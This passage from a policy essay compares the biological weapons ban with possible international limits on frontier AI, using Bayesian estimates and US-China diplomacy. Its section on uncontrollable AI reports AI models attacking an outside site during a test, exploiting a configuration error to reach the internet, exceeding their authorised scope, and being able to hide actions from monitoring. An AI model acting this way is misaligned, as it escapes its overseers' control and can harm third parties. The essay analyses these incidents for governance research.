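Anthropic's spending commitments may matter even more than its revenue. EconoTimes puts its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, which is about twenty years of revenue at the pace of the first nine months. The company is counting on much more growth, so a rule that froze AI at its present level could ruin it, even if it could keep selling everything it sells now. The chemical companies that accepted inspectors in the 1990s did not face a comparable risk.

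The profits are less certain than the revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, and WLRN describes investors' fears of an AI bubble. A crash would reduce the money at stake, and perhaps the companies' political influence, but there would still be demand for AI.

Ownership also changes who has to agree. Nixon could end the biological programme with a memorandum because the Army owned the laboratory and the factory. Companies own the most capable American models, so a president who wanted to stop the models would need a law, an emergency power or the companies' consent. So far the White House has sought their consent. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord under which the companies would accept internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord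 is voluntary, whereas the BWC is legally binding but has no inspectors.

Private ownership makes AI easier to control in some ways. A listed company has to publish accounts and describe its plans to investors, which no secret weapons laboratory did. AI companies are civilian businesses that advertise, whereas the Soviet government hid its biological programme inside an organisation that pretended to be civilian. Only a few companies are at the frontier, and most of them are in two countries.

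### Catching and punishing a cheat

Biological weapons work is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which outsiders can look for. Several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control chips as governments control the material for nuclear bombs. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting data centres and building hardware that alerts an international authority when it runs unauthorised code. No treaty has used any of these measures, and they would be less useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Still, AI compares well with biology on detection, and optimists could make more of this than they do.

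Detecting cheating is of little use unless the penalty outweighs the gain. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A government that believes this would expect an enormous gain from cheating. If the gain is 100 and the chance of exposure is 80%, the penalty must exceed 125 to deter cheating, unless exposure comes early enough to stop the project.

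The most obvious penalty for breaking an AI agreement is losing access to advanced chips, and the United States already imposes it on China. AsiaOne reports that the second-tier H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence, and that in November the Commerce Department tightened the limits further, including on foreign data centres where Chinese users rent computing power. These controls slow a rival, but they would deter cheating only if the United States were willing to lift them in return for compliance, because a country that is penalised either way has less reason to keep its promises. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept the controls out of the September talks.

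Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, deterring both from trying to dominate through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). This penalty would come faster than any the Soviet Union faced, but it would also be much more dangerous. A mistaken accusation, such as the one about Iraq in 2003, could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

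### AI that its makers cannot control

AI looks much harder to give up than biological weapons in terms of value, substitutes and revenue. The optimists' best reply is that AI may also be dangerous to its user. In 1969, American officials saw it as a drawback of biological agents that they were hard to control. If AI turned out to be equally hard to control, governments might come to see a powerful model as a threat to themselves and give less weight to its great military value.

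This is no longer only hypothetical. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, although the company itself had not set out to do so. In September, another of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves).

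VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The argument is stronger for AI than for biological weapons in one respect. A state could store germs fairly safely as long as it never used them, so the danger to the user mostly discouraged attacks. Both OpenAI incidents, however, happened during training or testing. If building an AI system is itself dangerous, that danger should discourage development as well as use.

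The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979 was a direct test of that idea, and the result is discouraging. The leak killed Soviet citizens, but the leadership moved production elsewhere and carried on, treating the deaths as the result of a fault in one plant rather than a reason to give up the weapons.

OpenAI has been far more open, but it also treated its incidents as faults to fix. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AFP reported that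 OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September.

The pause after the September incident had ended by 1 October. OpenAI had barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

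Fixing these problems makes AI more valuable as well as safer, because a model that reliably obeys is a better product and a better weapon. Developers therefore have strong reason to see uncontrollability as temporary. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger would produce lasting restraint only if governments concluded that nobody could fix it for a long time, if ever.

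#### Why shared danger favours joint action

Even a government that took the danger seriously might not stop developing AI if its rivals continued. Nixon's renunciation made sense whether or not the Soviet Union followed, because keeping the American weapons would not have protected the country from a Soviet attack. But a country that stops developing uncontrollable AI still faces the danger from its rival's system, and it also falls behind its rival.

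Suppose two countries are building powerful AI, and each project has an independent 10% chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100. If both build, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so each country's expected loss is 19. If one stops, the expected loss falls to 10, and if both stop, it falls to zero. Suppose also that a country gives up benefits worth 5 by stopping, and loses another 15 if its rival carries on.

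| Choice | Reduction in expected disaster loss | Cost of stopping | Net result for a country that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | 9 | 20 | −11 |
| Stop together | 19 | 5 | +14 |

Neither country should stop alone, but both gain by stopping together. The numbers are invented, and this result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of disaster. If each project had only a 1% chance, stopping together would prevent an expected loss of about 2 but mean giving up 5, so even a joint stop wouldn't be worthwhile. Governments therefore have to agree on roughly how dangerous AI is, as well as trust each other to stop.

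Uncontrollability is therefore a better argument for a treaty than for unilateral restraint. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the bioweapons record, because its most successful step was unilateral. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections after taking that step, but a country that had stopped developing AI would have to worry more about a rival's secret project.

### Why delaying a model is not renunciation

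OpenAI's pauses were costly. The company wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cared only about the next month's sales would not have done this, so the cruder versions of the argument about profit are wrong.

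But companies often delay products that don't work properly, because releasing them can cost more than waiting. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. It was trying to get a safe model to market and had not decided that such models should not exist.

The United States renounced the whole class of biological weapons, then destroyed its stocks and converted its factory, so restarting would have taken years. Other governments could at least see that a rival had given the weapons up, and they could join a treaty on the same terms. OpenAI, by contrast, could end its pauses whenever it judged that it was ready, and its competitors were free to keep training in the meantime and had a commercial reason to do so. No government has proposed a comparable act for AI, which would mean deleting its country's most capable models, closing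 or converting the data centres that trained them, and forbidding anyone to start again.

A company can come closer to renunciation by promising in advance to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later it completed the largest share sale in history, so investors don't seem to have punished it for the change. The new condition fits the calculation above, in which stopping alone is a mistake, so it doesn't show indifference to the danger. But it is strong evidence against expecting companies to hold back alone in a close race.

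### Washington and Beijing

Governments could solve that problem by stopping together, and the United States and China have at least been talking since September 2026. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert to Chinese officials on 20 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a few days later the two governments agreed to what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which is to meet by November.

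In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. This agenda is modest because it would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding without limiting what either country builds.

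Even sharing safety methods may be difficult. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. To explain how the more complex safety technologies worked, each side had to reveal sensitive information, which required a high degree of trust. The same problem could arise with AI, because a rival who sees a test that finds a dangerous capability also learns what the model can do.

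The November agreement on military decisions is weaker than the headlines suggested. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, whereas the 1925 Geneva Protocol was written down. The account of the November agreement comes from Bessent, who did not define a "major" military action. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is a broader aim and a vaguer commitment.

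American officials often mention the dangers of AI, but they rank them below the danger of falling behind China. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said again that the United States must stay ahead, and called its lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the National Security Council Review Group's meeting in October 1969, by contrast, nobody argued that an American lead in biological weapons was the best defence against Soviet ones.

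Trump's remarks support both readings. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit, Frudd reports, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition reflects the pessimists' point about profit, and Trump would have to sign any agreement.

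Beijing presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation. Xi said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". China is behind in the race and short of the best chips, so it has an interest in open technology and in rules that restrain the leader. That interest doesn't make its position insincere, but the Soviet Union also had self-interested reasons to propose a ban on biological weapons in 1971, and by the end of that year it was planning to break the ban.

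### What others have concluded from the BWC

Two publications draw lessons for AI from the BWC and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Wasil and colleagues think AI agreements need strong verification, while James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, thinks calls for such agreements are premature.

Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with the nuclear inspectorate, the chemical weapons treaty, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, and a group of states that coordinates export controls. They conclude that inspections were vital where they existed and that the lack of them undermined the BWC. This is plausible, but their cases support it less firmly than they suggest. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors then confirmed the violation. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining a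 treaty with inspectors, and did not lose its rights in the organisation until 2021. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty when relations collapsed over Ukraine. Inspections helped establish facts in these cases, but governments that badly wanted to cheat or leave still did so.

The comparison also leaves out each weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons have the most inspections and are the hardest to give up, while biological weapons have no inspections and few states want them. Looking only at inspections could lead researchers to mistake the effect of military value for the effect of the rules. The comparison also includes no talks that ended without an agreement, although that is the outcome people hoping for an AI treaty have most reason to fear.

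Wasil and colleagues also give two explanations for why the United States rejected the 2001 inspection protocol. In their summary they cite worries about proprietary information, but in their account of the BWC they cite doubts that the protocol could catch cheats. The first explanation suggests that an AI treaty should limit what inspectors can see, while the second suggests that it should let them see more. Both worries were present in 2001, but biodefence secrets probably mattered more than either, so an AI treaty would have to deal with military secrecy first.

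Wasil and colleagues' most useful evidence concerns states that comply. Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal at first, according to the inspectors' reports, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. A Chinese official considering an AI agreement could reasonably ask what China would gain by complying. Wasil and colleagues also observe that the nuclear and chemical organisations reward members with help in peaceful uses of the technology. For AI, the obvious reward would be access to advanced chips, which the United States is restricting.

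Lewis starts from the weapons themselves, which he calls "easy to create, but hard to use". He concludes that AI may help people design more sophisticated weapons but doesn't change the reasons for not using them. He thinks that AI is not a weapon, and that governments should amend existing treaties where it makes weapons more dangerous.

Lewis's history is careless. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China and the smaller state poisonings since. (The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.) He also underestimates how hard it has been to make the weapons work, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that most secret programmes struggled for years. If the difficulty lies partly in making the weapons, a technology that helps people make them could remove one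 of the main obstacles. And if AI made the weapons' effects more predictable, it would weaken the disincentive Lewis relies on.

Lewis is more convincing on how agreements come about. He thinks governments first need a shared sense of danger, such as the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created, and that adding participants makes agreement harder. The BWC is an exception to the first point, since no great scare preceded it. Governments agreed because the leading advocates thought they were giving up very little. A shared sense of danger may be necessary for an AI agreement because governments would expect to give up more.

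He also advises against letting company leaders take part as equals with states. That makes sense for decisions about war, but chemical companies helped write the inspection rules they later accepted. AI companies know their systems far better than any government does, and negotiators who didn't work closely with them would probably write worse rules. Lewis judged China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously. The Shenzhen talks have made his judgment of China partly out of date, though neither side has accepted a limit on what it develops.

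### Three goals for AI

The comparison depends on what governments are trying to control. In the table, "frontier limit" means a cap on how capable AI systems may become, and "safety rules" means compulsory testing, licences and audits that still let companies sell AI.

| Feature | Ban on AI-designed pathogens | Frontier limit | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low for nuclear powers at present | Very high | Some, through delay and disclosure |
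| Substitute | Nuclear weapons, for deterrence | None | Hardly needed, since states keep AI |
| Danger to the user | Widely accepted | Disputed | Accepted for particular faults |
| Revenue at stake | Very little | Most of the industry's expected growth | The cost of tests and delays |
| Who holds the technology | Governments, companies and laboratories | Mainly a few companies | Mainly a few companies |
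| Catching and punishing cheats | Hard to catch, weak penalties | Easier to catch, hard to punish | Feasible at home, hard between rivals |

A ban on AI-designed pathogens is the closest match, and states are already largely bound by one. The purpose test in Article I of the BWC applies regardless of how an agent was designed. It also permits legitimate science, which matters because researchers have already used AI to design viruses that attack harmful bacteria. Lewis suggests that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States make a political pledge not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, though he thinks this is unlikely for now. They would give up very little by making the pledge if they are obeying the BWC.

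Like the BWC, the pledge would be impossible to verify, and a government already breaking the treaty would break the pledge as well. It also wouldn't cover private individuals, who might now use commercial models to attempt what only states could do before. Governments would have to address that risk through rules for companies, such as requirements to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and screen DNA orders. These rules would cost companies little revenue, so the record gives some grounds for optimism about them.

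A limit on frontier AI development lacks nearly every feature that made the biological weapons ban easy to accept. It would take away a technology that armies want and investors have paid for, and it would need a definition of what it covers. Lewis notes that international controls on missile exports use payload and range as thresholds, and doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. The BWC's purpose test would not help, because a frontier limit would apply to companies with entirely peaceful aims.

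The limit would also preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, partly because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see a cap on AI in the same way if it came while the United States was ahead. American officials might in turn suspect China of using negotiations to slow the United States down, a risk Lewis warns about. A small number of places where companies can train frontier models and a widely shared fear of losing control would still favour a limit. The first condition holds to some extent, but the people who would have to decide do not yet share that fear.

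Binding safety rules fall between the two. Trump and Xi have both spoken in favour of some safety measures, and the companies in the White House accord have accepted the idea of outside auditors. The best precedent is the chemical industry, where companies welcomed inspections that applied equally to their competitors. A rule requiring every developer to finish the same tests would remove much of the disadvantage OpenAI faced when it paused alone, and would make a promise like the one Anthropic dropped easier to keep.

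However, chemical companies had stopped making the weapons that inspectors were looking for, whereas AI inspectors would examine companies' main product and could delay its sale. The objection that probably did most to defeat the BWC protocol would also apply to AI, because some AI companies and their models also serve the military. A government might let an auditor from its own country into such a company's laboratory, but it would be much slower to admit one from its chief rival.

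## How far the record should move expectations

A limit on frontier AI would require great powers to give up something they value highly, which the ban on biological weapons mostly did not. Even so, the ban's history is some evidence about whether they could accept such a limit. A short calculation with illustrative numbers gives a sense of how much that evidence should change our expectations.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give guidelines for this kind of calculation in historical case studies. They caution that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they still think the exercise is useful, partly because it pinpoints where scholars disagree.

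### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The claim to test is that great powers would usually keep a ban on something they want and can't replace. Keeping a ban here means that all of them comply for at least twenty years. The word "usually" matters because almost everyone would agree that such a ban might hold once.

Suppose someone gives this claim a 20% chance before looking at the bioweapons record. Their prior odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four.

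History supports a low starting figure, but not an exact one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. That total includes terms that victors imposed on losers, and it doesn't show how many agreements states kept. *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* comes closer to a success rate by classing 22 cases since the First World War as successes or failures. But a success rate for agreements would still leave out talks that ended without an agreement.

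Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds:

new odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The probability is the odds divided by 1 plus the odds.

Evidence that seems impressive can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, any party may leave the BWC with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" justify it, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has. But a government that wants biological weapons can stay in the treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did. If the chance of seeing no withdrawals is 95% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, the ratio is 1.06, and a 20% probability that the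 claim is true rises only to 21%.

### Adding restraint, then cheating

An optimist might point out that the United States, Britain and France gave up their biological weapons and that no state is known to have made a large biological attack since 1945. Suppose this restraint had a 0.8 chance of happening if great powers can keep bans that require sacrifices, and only a 0.2 chance if they can't. The likelihood ratio is then 4. A sceptic who thought there was a 20% chance that great powers can keep such bans (odds of 0.25) would, on the evidence of one treaty, raise it to 50% (odds of 1).

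The 0.2 is far too low if the weapons had little value to states with nuclear arms, because those states would probably have given them up even if they were incapable of keeping a ban on weapons they valued. Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model of arms control assumes that a state would arm without a deal, because otherwise "there would be no need for any deal". The United States in 1969 was close to the case this excludes, a state that would give up its biological weapons without a deal.

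Suppose instead that the chance of restraint was 0.6 even if the claim is false. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33 and the probability is 25%. The same restraint now justifies a rise of five percentage points instead of thirty.

The Soviet Union's unpunished cheating is evidence against the claim that great powers can keep costly bans. They could still fail to punish a violation of this one if the claim is true, so suppose the chance of that is 0.4. If the claim is false, the chance is higher, say 0.7. The ratio is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, which lowers the odds from 0.33 to 0.19 and the probability to about 16%. On these numbers, the whole record leaves the sceptic slightly more sceptical than before.

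### Which input matters most

The table varies only one input, the chance that states would have shown the same restraint even if they couldn't keep a ban that required them to give up something valuable.

| Chance of restraint if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after restraint | Belief after restraint and cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 33% | 22% |
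| 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 12.5% |

Whether the record is encouraging depends on this input. With the cheating included, the final figure is above 20% only if states unable to keep costly bans would have had less than about a 46% chance of showing restraint anyway. Optimists therefore need to show that states wanted the weapons they gave up, since more evidence that they gave them up doesn't help the optimists' case much.

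The final figure also depends on how likely unpunished cheating would be if the claim were true. Lowering that probability from 0.4 to 0.2 gives 9%, and raising it to 0.6 gives 22%. As long as cheating is evidence against the claim, the figure stays below the 25% we get from restraint alone.

The starting figure affects where someone ends up much more than how far they move. With the main set of numbers, a person who starts at 10% ends at 8%, and one who starts at 40% ends at 34%. The two still disagree about AI almost as much as before, so their disagreement must come mostly from something other than biological weapons.

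### Why the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if restraint and unpunished cheating are independent once we know whether the claim is true. They aren't, because the weapons' military value affected both. Governments can easily give up a weapon of little use, and they have less reason to risk a confrontation over a rival's secret stock of it. Other governments might have reacted much more strongly to cheating on a ban that had required a large sacrifice from them. If so, their weak response to the Soviet programme is weaker evidence about such bans, and the chance of that response if the claim is true might be 0.6 rather than 0.4. The final figure would then be 22%.

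The Soviet programme also affects the judgement about restraint. One great power thought the weapons were worth a huge secret effort, so they may have been more tempting than the Americans believed, and the 0.6 chance of restraint if the claim is false may be too high. Lowering it to 0.5 and keeping the original numbers for cheating gives 19%.

It would be better to estimate the chance of the restraint and the cheating together, but splitting them is tempting because few people have reliable intuitions about such a mixed record. The main calculation implies that the chance of the whole record is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if the claim is true and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it is false. A modest overlap between the two kinds of evidence could remove this small difference. The fair result is a range from about 16% to 25%, which includes the starting figure of 20%.

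### Counting the ban as one past case

A second method starts from how often bans hold when compliance requires sacrifice, and treats the BWC as one more case. The initial belief is a Beta(1,4) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and four failures. Its average is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the BWC counts as a full success, the average rises to 2/6, or 33%.

States gave up little by accepting the BWC, so it should count for less than a full case. Statisticians use a power prior when old data may not fit a new problem. A weight of 0 discards the old data, and a weight of 1 pools them fully with the new data (*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, 2026). *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) applies this method to medical trials that test a treatment on several groups of patients, where results from one group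 may be only partly relevant to another.

For a single success with weight w, the average becomes

(1 + w) / (5 + w).

With a weight of 0.25, this is 1.25/5.25, or about 24%, close to the 25% from the first method before accounting for the cheating. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since the low weight and the low likelihood ratio both reflect the judgement that the weapons were easy to give up. The methods also estimate slightly different things. The first gives the chance that bans on things that are hard to give up usually hold, and the second gives the expected share of those bans that hold.

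With this starting belief, counting a success with weight w multiplies the odds by 1 + w. A fully relevant success has a weight of 1 and therefore a ratio of 2. The optimist's ratio of 4 corresponds to a weight of 3, which treats one treaty as three successes, each requiring states to give up as much as a limit on AI would.

Calling the BWC a success is also generous, given the Soviet programme. Counting it as half a success and half a failure, still with a total weight of 0.25, gives 21%, and counting it as a failure gives 19%. The choice makes little difference because the weight is so low.

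The result also depends on how firmly someone holds the initial belief. A Beta(2,8) distribution also has an average of 20%, but it works as if we had seen ten cases instead of five, so a full success raises the average to only 27%, and a success with weight 0.25 raises it to 22%. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a similar rule for forecasting when AI will match human abilities, in which a number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly the estimate changes.

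*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* derives the best weight from how much the old and new data differ. That can't be done for AI, because great powers have never agreed to an AI ban that required them to give up much, so there is no AI data to compare with the bioweapons record. The weight of 0.25 is instead a judgement about how closely AI resembles biological weapons. A higher weight would be reasonable for a ban on AI-designed pathogens, which would require great powers to give up much less, but the starting figure should be higher too.

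### Arguing from one precedent

People often draw much larger conclusions from a single case. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people hold back valuable technologies more often than they think. In the comments, readers argued over whether governments that still allowed gain-of-function research could be expected to control AI. One reader objected that people who are very confident because of one analogous case should either check other cases or explain why that case is far more relevant than the rest of the evidence. The objection applies equally to an optimist whose only case is the BWC.

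Experiments on forecasting give it some support. In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts relying on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the conflict. Forecasts made this way were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

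INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that having at least two analogies reduced forecast errors by 39%. The extra analogies may not explain the whole reduction, because experts who can think of two probably know more to begin with. Predicting one decision is also easier than predicting whether a ban will last for decades.

Other arms agreements are better tests than the BWC of whether states will accept limits on weapons they value. Between the world wars, according to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers limited the building of capital ships, the largest warships, but not arms in general. A broader agreement would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy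 an entire class of missiles, with extensive inspections. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Adding even one such case can change the estimate as much as the BWC did. With a Beta(1,4) prior, counting the BWC as a success with weight 0.25 gives an average of 24%. Adding the failure to limit arms in general between the wars, with weight 0.5 because those arms mattered more to their owners, lowers the average to 1.25/5.75, or about 22%. Counting the INF Treaty as a success, also with weight 0.5, then raises it to 28%, though that count is debatable because the treaty collapsed after three decades.

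### Choosing the case to fit the conclusion

Anyone can make the record look better or worse by choosing which cases to count. Grace lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value but that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also includes biological weapons, but adds in brackets "or maybe these just aren't useful". The list is good evidence that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the technologies that nobody held back. It also mixes national rules with agreements between rivals, which are much harder to keep.

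*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly on the grounds that it has the longest record of rival superpowers "successfully developing" ways to verify agreements and build trust. The paper acknowledges that other analogies offer insights, but says that using several "would fragment our argument". Choosing a case partly for its success is defensible in a paper looking for useful methods, but it would be a serious mistake in a forecast, because a case chosen that way can't show how likely success is.

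Whether a treaty counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. A commenter on the forum post *Lessons for AI governance from the biological weapons* recalls that the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, was very hard to reopen, but that Donald Rumsfeld and others managed it after thirty years. In 2000 the treaty would have looked like a success for restraint that required sacrifice, but the United States withdrew two years later. The BWC has lasted longer, but great powers have had less reason to leave it.

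To avoid these errors, a forecaster would have to set the rules for including cases and judging success before looking at the outcomes. The rules would cover failed talks as well as signed treaties, and would weight each case by how much the parties gave up. Optimists and pessimists would then both give the BWC a low weight, because its parties gave up little.

### Possible and likely

A single clear success can prove that something is possible, but is weak evidence that it is likely. Even a fully relevant success raised the estimate only from 20% to 33%. The BWC doesn't quite prove even that a ban requiring significant sacrifice is possible, because most of its members gave up so little.

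A precedent can be useful even when it leaves the odds of successful AI governance almost unchanged. Hatz finds that researchers use the nuclear precedent partly to make ambitious AI proposals respectable enough to discuss. Using it this way supports considering a ban on dangerous AI but doesn't justify expecting one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes whether restraint is possible from whether it is likely. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as evidence that an enormous effort to restrain AI should be possible. But one of his biggest concerns about relying on restraint is that serious efforts are so unlikely, especially between countries. The war is also a better precedent for effort than for restraint, because the Allies were trying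 to build more weapons than their enemies.

Carlsmith also explains how a forecast could help make itself true. In his example, a country thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. The country has a strong reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but it may prefer to wait if it expects its rival to hold back, because rushing would then add 40 percentage points to the risk. A government that treats a 16% chance of keeping a ban as proof that the ban will fail could therefore give up an agreement that both sides wanted.

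### Restraint that leaves no record

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, thinks people are too pessimistic because abandoned technologies leave few records. The weapons that states built and the treaties that failed are well known, but a project dropped at an early stage may be recorded only in a footnote or a closed archive. Maas's examples include weapons designed to scatter radioactive material, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

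The size of the correction depends on what people are counting. Suppose known cases contain one success for every four failures, but historians have missed half the successes and none of the failures. The true ratio is then two to four, which raises the success rate from 20% to 33%. A correction that large may be reasonable for projects that one government dropped on its own, but it is much too large for bans between great powers, which involve negotiations, speeches and signed texts. If historians have missed only a tenth of those successes, the rate rises from 20% to about 22%. Starting the main calculation from 22% raises the result from 16% to 18%.

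Maas also points out that when a state gives up a promising technology, people later tend to assume it could never have worked. The low opinion of biological weapons could be partly a mistake of this kind, since most states stopped before finding out what the weapons could do. That possibility affects the most important input, the chance of restraint if states lack the ability to keep costly bans. If it lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.5, the two corrections together bring the final result back to about 20%, where the calculation began.

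Maas also concludes only that the history should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, and he accepts that several conditions that helped in the past look weaker for AI. Missing records can also hide failures. Without defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union, historians might still count it among the states that complied with the BWC. If the records of great-power bans miss a tenth of the failures as well as a tenth of the successes, the starting figure goes back to 20% and the final result to 19%.
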